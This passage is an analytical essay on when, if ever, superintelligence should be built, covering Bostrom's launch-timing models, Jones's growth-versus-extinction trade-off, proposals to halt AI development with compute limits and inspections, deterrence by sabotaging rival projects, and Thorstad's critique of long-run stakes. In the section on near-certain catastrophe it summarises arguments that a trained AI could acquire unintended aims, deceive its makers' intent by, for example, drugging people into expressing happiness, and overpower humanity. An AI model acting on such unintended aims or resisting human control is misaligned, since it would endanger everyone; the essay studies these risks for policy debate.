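He then supposes that life after the launch is twice as good, which shortens the wait. Finally, he allows for people's dislike of gambling with their lives. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. Studies in health economics suggest that people value a lifespan roughly in proportion to its length raised to the power 0.74. Doubling a lifespan then makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable, which is less than the two times needed to make up for a 50% chance of death.

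The table shows how these changes affect the wait if safety improves by 10% a year. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Risk at launch, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
| Life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | 24.7% |
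| Dislike of gambles | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |

The waits differ by a few years, but in every version people launch with at least a 15% chance of extinction, a risk no other industry would consider. Launching is still worthwhile in these models because people also die during every year of waiting, and because the models count no loss from extinction beyond the deaths of those alive at the time.

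The prospect of a better life can justify only so much risk. At a 3% discount rate and 10% safety progress, launching immediately is never the best choice when the risk is above about 34%, even if life afterward would be infinitely good. When the benefit is that large, almost all that matters is the chance of reaching it, and above 34% a year of safety work raises that chance by more than a year of ordinary mortality lowers it.

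### A pause at the end

Nobody can launch a superintelligence today, and safety work may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the time before a deployable system exists and a deliberate pause after that. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can study the actual system and use its help. In his scenarios, risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause and at 25% a year for the next year. Together, these two periods remove about 48% of the risk. The rate then slows to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% a year after that.

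Suppose the system will be ready in five years and the risk of launching it falls by 10% a year until then. If a launch today would carry a 50% risk, the risk will be about 30% when the system is ready. The best pause is then 1.3 years, which brings the risk down to about 15%. If today's risk is 20%, the best pause is less than four months, and if it is 80%, the best pause is three years. Pauses of 0.3 and 1.3 years recur throughout Bostrom's results because he assumes safety progress slows at those points. A longer period of rapid safety progress would justify a longer pause.

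If developers can also choose when to build the system, it is often best to build it sooner and use part of the time saved for the pause. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the case with a 20% starting risk, they would build it immediately instead of in five years, and then pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be about 10.5% instead of 8.2%, but people would have superintelligence four years sooner.

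A plan that responds to evidence is also better than a fixed date. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it each time they have reduced its risk by a further 20%. More dangerous systems are more likely to fail the tests. In the scenario where the system takes five years and safety improves by 10% a year, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In other scenarios it shortens the pause, because repeated passes show that further delay is unnecessary. Bostrom notes that testing has value only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

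Changes in ordinary mortality could alter the best length for a pause more than testing does. If near-superintelligent systems made war or bioterrorism more likely, waiting would become more dangerous. But if doctors learned to reverse aging without superintelligence, people could wait longer. In one scenario, where the system is ready now and carries an 80% risk, the best pause is 6.3 years under today's mortality. It rises to 18 years if mortality falls to the level that superintelligence would otherwise have brought, and to 34 years if people also discount the future at 1.5% a year instead of 3%. One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though it would greatly change his results. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile.

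Bostrom does not recommend a policy. He writes that nobody fully controls the timing and that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. The approach he favors, moving quickly and then pausing at the very end, also has a practical weakness, because the end is when rival companies and governments will be under the most pressure to keep going. If they cannot stop then, people will have hurried toward the danger without getting the safety benefit that was supposed to justify the hurry.

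### Who gains from haste

The best launch date varies from person to person. Under the basic rule, if the risk falls by 10% a year, someone with ten years left to live should accept a launch once the risk reaches about 48%, while someone with sixty years left should wait until it reaches about 13%. If the risk starts at 50%, the first person would wait about four months and the second almost thirteen years. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

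Many theories of public policy give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, an approach called prioritarianism. Bostrom thinks this favors launching superintelligence earlier, because the sick, the old and the poor would mostly benefit. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that people there still have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries.

Bostrom accepts that the best launch date would be significantly later if a person who reaches about seventy has already had a full life and gains little from more years. The old would then gain little from an early launch, while the young could lose the decades they need to reach seventy. But he rejects this view of a full life. He thinks it seems attractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. Even now, old people value their time highly. In one study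 of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

### The same rule on the impersonal view

The timing rule also works for the impersonal view if the hazard to humanity as a whole replaces the risk of individual death. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from Bostrom's paper. As in the earlier calculation of when delay lowers total risk, let $h$ be the yearly existential hazard from everything except superintelligence, which a successful launch ends. If the risk from superintelligence falls at the steady rate $k$, humanity's chance of surviving is highest when people launch once that risk has fallen to

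$$p^* = \frac{h}{h+k}.$$

The formula is the person-affecting rule with $h$ in place of $m_0$ and zero in place of $m_1$. It leaves out the value lost through delay itself, which is tiny if the future is very long. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that gives a similar condition.

The table compares the two views when safety improves by 10% a year and the risk starts at 50%.

| View | Yearly hazard before launch | Launch when risk falls to | Wait |
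|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting | 2.5% (individual death) | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
| Impersonal, low hazard | 0.1% (existential) | 0.9% | about 38 years |
| Impersonal, high hazard | 1% (existential) | 8.7% | about 17 years |

With a hazard of 0.1% a year, launching after 9.4 years gives humanity about an 81% chance of survival, while waiting 38 years gives it about 95%. But under Bostrom's mortality assumption, about 61% of the people alive today would die during the longer wait, compared with 21% during the shorter one, so the two moral views conflict. They nearly agree at a hazard of 1% a year, where humanity's chance of survival would be about 74% on the person-affecting schedule and 77% if it waited until the best date for survival.

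Steady progress of 10% a year for 38 years is a generous assumption. If progress slowed to 2% a year, as it eventually does in the phased model, the person-affecting rule would allow a launch at a risk of about 54%. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, the impersonal rule would still require waiting until the risk fell to about 5%. When safety research is slow, the person-affecting rule therefore allows a launch much earlier than the impersonal rule does.

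### Trading extinction risk for wealth

Bostrom's thresholds are much higher when they account for longer life as well as wealth. The economist Chad Jones considers both benefits in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), a study of how long a society should keep using an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. In the 2023 working paper of the same name, the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Jones says he made up the extinction figure to illustrate the trade-off.

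Let $g$ be the growth rate and $\delta$ the yearly chance of extinction. Let $v$ be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Society should keep using the AI as long as

$$\delta\,v < g.$$

Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about \$250,000 and yearly consumption per person at about \$40,000, so their ratio, $v$, is about 6. At first, the yearly risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption and growth adds 10%, so the AI is worth using. As people get richer, they have more to lose and $v$ rises. They should stop using the AI when $v$ reaches 10, because the risk then offsets the gain from growth.

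How soon that happens depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, as it did in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

| $\gamma$ | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If $\gamma$ is 1, people should use the AI for forty years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If $\gamma$ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years. If the AI carries a 2% yearly risk instead of 1%, they should not use it at all in any of these cases, because the risk from a year of use would be as bad as losing 12% of consumption, and the year would add only 10%. Nobody can rule out either level of risk, so the right period of use could be anywhere from zero to forty years.

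When $\gamma$ is greater than 1, the value of a year of life has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth would justify only a small risk of extinction. That limit does not apply to the value of living longer, because a longer life adds more years, which are what extinction takes away. Jones concludes that if AI greatly reduced mortality, large existential risks could be acceptable even to someone who discounts the future very little. The case for building superintelligence soon therefore depends mainly on medicine, and it would be much weaker if superintelligence made people rich without making them live longer.

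*'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024), a blog post, extends Jones's model to let people pause to make AI safer. According to a correction added in August 2025, an error in the original code caused it to miss the best solution. With the new code, pausing turns out to be worthwhile in some cases.

### Objections to the moral standard

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's model counts people's well-being but mostly ignores what they want. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but if he is right, the model would justify subjecting people, for their own good, to a gamble they would refuse.

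Häggström also objects that many people, himself included, care about future generations. Bostrom expects the effects of people's concern for one another to roughly cancel out, because an old person may want a delay for the sake of a grandchild, while a young person may want haste for the sake of a grandparent. That seems reasonable for people alive today. But people who are not yet born cannot die while waiting for superintelligence, so concern for them mostly favors delay.

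How much people care about future generations is hard to measure. One commenter on Bostrom's paper cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. But even modest concern for future generations greatly changes the best launch date. Another reader reran the basic model, assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20% starting risk and 10% safety progress, the wait grows from eight months to eleven years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 more years to about 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to about 6%.

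The same reader's sharper objection was that Bostrom treats the chance of catastrophe as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The simple model therefore gives the same score to a 97% chance of killing everyone and to a policy of killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second policy monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because the survivors of the second could rebuild.

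Bostrom replied that he meant the simple model to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models add some of what it leaves out. He also argued that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to continue, even if the expected results are the same. Both replies are fair, but the models are still a poor guide to action. The later models also accept high risks. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the basic timing rule allows a launch at 32%. And if killing people is morally different from exposing them to danger, then adding up expected years of life is not enough to determine whether a launch is permissible.

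Other readers pointed out that some outcomes are worse than early death. A superintelligence that obeyed a few powerful people might help them keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a life in servitude lasted as long as the good life and was as bad as the good life is good, each percentage point of this risk would count as much as two points of extinction risk in the simple model.

The reasoning is also troubling when applied to the past. In the simple model, a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years is enough to justify a 97% chance of extinction. One commenter on Bostrom's paper observed that earlier generations could have used the same argument to justify risking extinction for a slim chance of immortality. If people in 1700 had done so, probably nobody alive today would exist, and a strict person-affecting view would have counted that as no loss.

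Bostrom defends studying the person-affecting view as one part of a more complicated morality, perhaps as one member of a "moral parliament" that gives weight to several theories. He does not claim that the view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a kind of "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion policymakers may still act on. Working out what follows from a moral view is useful when many people partly hold it. But Bostrom also calls surgery the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence without repeating that the analogy holds only on the person-affecting view, and his models do not support the broader claim.

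The analogy with surgery leaves out that patients usually decide for themselves whether to have an operation. Launching superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk, including people who had refused it. Häggström would first require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

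## The case for halting or slowing AI, and whether it can be done

Häggström's condition would rule out building superintelligence for now, because nobody has asked the world's population for its consent. Other writers reach the same conclusion because they think the danger is extreme. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whoever made it. They want governments to ban its development worldwide.

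### The argument from near-certain catastrophe

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with how companies make AI, according to AI Frontiers' 2025 *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. A model contains billions of numbers, and an automated process adjusts them until the model reliably gives good answers. Engineers can read the numbers but cannot tell from them what the model will do in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to growing a plant without knowing much about its DNA.

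They then argue that training shapes an AI's behavior without giving it the aims its makers intended. Evolution favored people who found energy-rich food, but it gave them a taste for sugar rather than a desire for calories. Once people had enough control over their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. An AI trained to win human approval might likewise end up wanting something that coincided with approval only during training. With enough power, it might get what it wanted by drugging people into expressing happiness.

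Such an AI might harm people without hating them, much as people destroy the forests where orangutans live because they want the land. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how a superintelligence would win a conflict with humans. Similarly, anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a human without being able to predict its moves.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at over 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. An estimate that high requires great confidence in every step of the argument. If the AI must acquire unintended aims, those aims must be incompatible with human survival, and the AI must overcome all resistance, then the three steps must average about 96.5% each to give a total of 90%. The chess comparison supports only the step about overcoming resistance.

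However, a halt could be worthwhile at much lower risk. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

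The larger the risk from superintelligence, the less a halt has to reduce it to be worthwhile. With other dangers at 0.1% a year, as in the earlier example, a thirty-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts a 10% risk to below about 7.3%, or a 90% risk to below about 89.7%.

A risk that high would also justify a long wait for the sake of people alive today. Under Bostrom's basic timing rule, if the risk starts at 90% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about fifteen years. His rule and MIRI's proposal therefore conflict less than their slogans do, provided that research makes AI safer.

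### Taking risks with other people's lives

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks the head of an AI company has an even stronger duty to hold back, because nobody knows the probability of disaster, eight billion lives are at stake, and AI companies, unlike the driver, don't ask the people they put at risk.

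The potential benefits of AI are also far greater than five minutes saved, which weakens the taxi comparison. If Bostrom is right about medicine, the taxi is taking dying passengers to a hospital, though they would still expect the driver to ask them before taking the risk.

Häggström accepts that people cannot avoid all risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept from AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström does not state his own Faust parameter, but thinks the current risk is well into double digits. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases, since $0.98^{35} \approx 0.49$.

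In medicine, informed consent lets each patient refuse. Häggström does not want to extend this to AI, because giving every person a veto would prohibit almost any large project. In the 2025 paper he asks instead for democratic consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. A year later he asked for consent from a solid majority of the world's population, which is a much stricter standard. Americans make up about 4% of humanity, so an American election could approve a project that endangers everyone else. But no institution exists that could hold a world vote.

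A halt also affects people who have not agreed to it, including patients whom superintelligence might have saved, so the principle of consent alone does not settle whether to halt. But drug regulators already withhold untested drugs from patients who want them, even though the danger falls mostly on those patients, and the case for restraint is stronger when the danger falls on everyone.

### The October 2025 statement

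On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public firmly supports going ahead and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement.

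*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, who managed Donald Trump's campaign, also signed. Support therefore crosses political lines, but signing a short statement requires little of a signatory, and people who agree with it may disagree about how to carry it out.

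The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. If he got that figure by subtracting the 5% from 100%, his conclusion does not follow, because people can want more regulation without opposing superintelligence. The 64% figure is better evidence of support for a halt.

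Russell describes the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban "in the usual sense." It would require developers to show that superintelligence is safe before they build it, instead of requiring critics to show that it is dangerous. But the conditions leave open how much expert agreement would count as a consensus. If a few dissenting experts could prevent one, the prohibition might never end, and if a bare majority were enough, it might end too early.

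### Four different proposals

Bloomberg described the statement as a call for a "ban" in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), but that word covers several quite different policies.

| Proposal | What it restricts | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | All work toward superintelligence | Never |
| Conditional halt | All work toward superintelligence | When the work meets agreed conditions |
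| Slower pace | The speed of development | When development is complete |
| Short pause before deployment | The launch of a finished system | After months or a few years of safety work |

Few people explicitly defend a permanent ban. The actor Stephen Fry, who signed the statement, comes close when he calls superintelligence "a frontier too far". Under a permanent ban, humanity would have to face every other danger without a superintelligence's help. The ban might also amount to the permanent stagnation that Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe, depending on how much people could achieve with more limited AI.

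MIRI and the Future of Life Institute both want a halt that would lift only once certain conditions are met. Scher and colleagues at MIRI suggest more specific conditions than the institute's statement does. Before the halt lifts, alignment researchers might need a record of solving problems over many years, and agreement that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments might also need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build the superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think meeting these conditions could take decades.

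Team Human, described in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), is a campaign for an international agreement to slow down AI. Slowing down helps only if people use the time to make AI safer. Otherwise, as Gan's model showed, it just prolongs the dangerous period. The AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 is closer to a halt, but a date alone would not ensure that researchers had made it safe by then.

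Bostrom favors letting developers train the system at full speed and then pausing briefly before deployment, because researchers can learn most from the actual system. Scher and colleagues want to stop early because the system itself may be dangerous. They think nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous AI. Once one exists, authorities have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another, which requires much more intrusive inspections.

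### Can people stop a profitable technology?

Bostrom argued in 2002 that people probably cannot stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed. Nielsen replies that commercial potential can change, because public opposition and regulation can raise a technology's costs until companies no longer find it worth developing.

Nielsen's example is nuclear power. He thinks its opponents plausibly stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to explore, though they did not win a worldwide ban. US regulators approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012, and nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%. Cheap natural gas and construction overruns also contributed to the industry's decline. France still gets most of its electricity from reactors, and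 China is building many more. The example supports Nielsen's claim that people can slow a profitable technology, but it does not show that they can halt one everywhere.

Restraint on human reproductive cloning has been more complete. After Scottish scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of people, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against it. The United States has never passed a federal ban. Chinese researchers announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method in 2018, so cloning a person may well be possible, but nobody has produced credible evidence of having done it. However, few people want a clone, attempts usually fail, and a cloned child would give no country an advantage over its rivals.

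Such restraint can break down. In a related case in 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, despite a broad scientific consensus that it was too early to try. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and the prohibition largely survived. A single violation of a ban on superintelligence might leave no chance to restore the ban.

Recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, is the best precedent for a conditional halt. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments. Researchers largely complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules in February 1975. The US government issued guidelines the following year, and by 1982 it had approved insulin made by genetically modified bacteria. The halt worked, and a profitable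 industry followed. But the halt lasted only months and depended on a small community of academic scientists with little money at stake.

Unlike any of these technologies, AI combines huge expected profits with great military value. Still, public opposition already affects it. Ferguson (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that local opponents blocked or delayed at least 48 American data-center projects, worth $156 billion, in 2025. But he also estimates that the industry may spend up to $9 trillion over five years. Nielsen argues that public sentiment and law can reduce profits, but companies can also use their profits to influence both. A political group backed by an OpenAI cofounder and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz raised more than $125 million in a year to oppose AI rules.

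Bostrom's claim covers only technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. The most advanced AI currently depends on thousands of specialized chips, and chipmakers depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Nielsen thinks a competitor might need well over a decade to match those machines. In this respect AI is easier to control than the microscopic robots that worried Bostrom in 2002.

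### Checking that a halt is real

MIRI's plan for a halt relies on those chips. Under its *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, governments would prohibit training runs of more than $10^{24}$ floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic, and require developers to report in advance any run of more than $10^{22}$. By Scher and colleagues' figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the upper limit would allow. People could keep using existing models.

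Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) and move it to a facility open to international inspectors. The inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first, because methods for checking chips remotely are still immature.

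The limits leave small clusters unmonitored. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed perform about $8 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second. They would take about two weeks to reach the reporting threshold and four years to reach the $10^{24}$ limit, so a small hidden cluster could quickly break the reporting rule but not the main prohibition.

Better training methods are a bigger problem for this plan. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same protection, the sixteen-chip limit would have to fall below a single chip within three years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

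MIRI therefore also wants to prohibit research into better methods, even though Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea". They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. This is probably the weakest part of the plan, because research can't be detected by satellite the way a large data center can.

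The halt would also have to cover nearly every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. They therefore propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would press other countries to join, with sanctions if necessary.

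They concede that governments could abuse the monitoring, but think the present course is more likely to lead to authoritarian rule, because it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That is a reason to accept some risk of abuse, but governments might still keep their new powers after the halt ended.

### Why developers race

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Häggström offers four reasons why companies keep developing AI even though their leaders have publicly acknowledged the danger. They may think somebody else will build superintelligence if they do not, or that humanity will be better off if their company builds it first. They may also be confident of solving alignment in time, or be responding to commercial pressure.

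A company that believes it is the safest can see racing as responsible. Suppose each of two companies thinks its own superintelligence would carry a 15% risk and its rival's 25%. Each will think that winning makes the world safer. Both might still prefer an agreement to wait until the risk fell to 5%, but neither can bring that about by stopping alone.

Governments face a similar problem. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose a way to deal with it. They warn that rivalry could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. By their account, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as high.

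*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because each country would suspect the others of continuing in secret. The paper proposes deterrence instead. If one country approached superintelligence, its rivals would be in danger whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so they would have a reason to disable the project before it succeeded.

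Hendrycks and colleagues call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly launch a cyberattack on a data center's cooling or power supply. As a last resort, it might bomb the data center or threaten other targets. Building data centers deep underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and would not protect them from hackers or disloyal staff. If every government understood that rivals could sabotage its project, none would try to build superintelligence alone, and this stalemate might postpone superintelligence without a treaty.

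Nuclear deterrence has the advantage that everyone can recognize a nuclear attack. Rivals would find it much harder to agree on when an AI project had become dangerous enough to sabotage, especially if its progress came from better methods rather than a larger data center. A government might also doubt that its rivals would risk a war over a computer program, and if it was wrong, their attempt to prevent an AI catastrophe could start one.

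To reduce these dangers, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on what each kind of attack means, place data centers far from cities, and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Their plan is closer to MIRI's than it first appears, because deterrence works better with inspections, and MIRI's coalition could turn to stronger measures if diplomacy and sanctions failed to stop a violator. But the deterrence plan includes no conditions for deciding when superintelligence is safe to build, so it could delay the danger without preparing anyone for it.

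### What happens when a halt ends

Companies could keep buying chips under MIRI's plan, because they could still run existing models. If the world's supply of computing power doubled every year, developers would have 32 times as much after a five-year halt. The first to resume could then advance as far in one step as it otherwise would have in several. Researchers would lose the chance to study the systems in between, so some of the safety gained during the halt might be lost when it ended.

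The size of the jump depends on what else the halt covers. If the supply of chips kept growing and research made training three times as efficient each year, developers' effective computing power would grow by a factor of about 7,800 in five years. If governments stopped research, the factor would be 32, and if they also froze the supply of chips, there would be no jump.

The way a halt ends matters too. MIRI's draft treaty would let an international agency change the limits on training, so it could raise them in small steps. Accumulated computing power is much more dangerous if the agreement collapses and everyone rushes to use it at once than if the limits rise gradually. Scher and colleagues recognize that a country could break out of the agreement quickly by using existing chips. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might force such a country to spend a decade or more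 rebuilding, but their plan keeps the chips because they think governments would be more likely to accept that.

Whether to attempt a halt therefore depends partly on the chance that it will last. Suppose that superintelligence carries a 20% risk if the race continues, 5% after a successful halt, and 30% after a halt that collapses. If $q$ is the chance that the halt succeeds, it lowers the risk when

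$$0.05\,q + 0.30\,(1-q) < 0.20, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q > 40\%.$$

For someone who thinks the three risks are 90%, 50% and 95%, a chance of success just over 11% is enough to justify attempting a halt. These numbers are invented, but they show why people at MIRI can reasonably support a halt that will probably fail, while people who think the danger is smaller might want more assurance that it would work.

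### Where things stand in December 2026

No government has adopted a halt, and recent American policy mostly concerns oversight. According to Ferguson, President Trump signed an order on June 2 that asks some companies to submit powerful new models for a voluntary government review thirty days before release. The review might delay a release by a few weeks at most, and the order does not limit training.

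On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. The accord could improve oversight, although it sets no deadline for the auditors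 to finish their work. But none of these commitments obliges a company to delay a model.

Anthropic has also been circulating a draft AI bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That is nearly the opposite of the October 2025 statement, which would require evidence of safety first. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. If passed, the bill would mainly affect oversight, and would affect timing only in the rare case that a court blocked a model.

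Any worldwide halt would need the United States and China, whose presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. So far the talks have not changed the timing or oversight of AI development. Still, in June Ferguson had seen little sign of an AI arms-control agreement, and a treaty like MIRI's would have to begin with talks like these.

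Pressure to slow down is also coming from inside the companies. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, November 24) that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Some insiders think they can fix the problem, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

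The employees' doubts alone do not change timing or oversight. If the companies respond by withholding models, the public will get them later, but development can continue. A company could use a model it considers too dangerous to release to help build the next one.

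## Whether the long-run stakes are as large as the argument needs

A long delay would deprive many people alive today of their chance at a longer life, so the case for it depends heavily on how much of humanity's distant future is at stake. Bostrom's calculation of astronomical waste makes the stakes enormous because it treats a civilization that gets through its dangerous transition as safe for a very long time. Thorstad challenges that assumption in *High risk, low reward*. He accepts for the sake of argument that future people count as much as present ones and that people should maximize expected value. But he argues that if existential risk is high and stays high, a civilization that escapes catastrophe this century will probably meet one soon afterward.

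### Thorstad's formula

Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth $v$, that each carries the same risk $r$ of existential catastrophe, and that nothing of value happens after a catastrophe. The expected value of the future is then

$$V = v\left[(1-r) + (1-r)^2 + \dots\right] = v\,\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

Ord puts the risk for this century at one in six. If every later century were equally dangerous, humanity could expect only five more centuries.

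Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction $f$ and leave later risks unchanged. Their chance of surviving the century rises by $fr$. If they survive, they gain this century, worth $v$, and the expected value of the centuries after it, which is again $V$. The cut is therefore worth

$$fr\,(v + V) = fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv.$$

The risk $r$ has canceled out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Halving a larger risk saves more lives this century, but the future it saves is shorter. Removing this century's risk entirely is worth only one century.

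With eight billion people alive at a time, one century of human existence still amounts to 800 billion years of life. But the formula removes the huge multiplier behind Bostrom's claim that tiny reductions in risk outweigh any ordinary good. Cutting this century's risk by a trillionth of its size would be worth about ten months of one person's life, and Thorstad thinks that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

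A constant risk also weakens the case for putting safety ahead of speed. If the risk is one in six every century, an extra percentage point of safety this century is worth about six years of human existence, compared with Bostrom's figure of 10 million years for a future lasting a billion years.

Thorstad then tries to restore the large stakes by letting the value of each century grow over time. If value grows with the square of time, the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times as much as this one. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 4.5 times the value of the present century if risk stays constant at 20%, and about 50,000 times if it stays constant at 0.2%. Growth therefore raises the stakes far more for optimists about risk than for pessimists. If value grows with the cube of time, as it might if settlers spread through space in every direction, the figure at 20%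 risk rises to about 60. That is no longer small, but the expansion would have to start almost immediately.

Lasting reductions in risk also do less than one might expect. Cutting the risk from 20% to 10% in every century, forever, raises humanity's expected future from four centuries to nine.

### The time of perils

The stakes are large again if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilization has gained the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. On this hypothesis, risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives this period.

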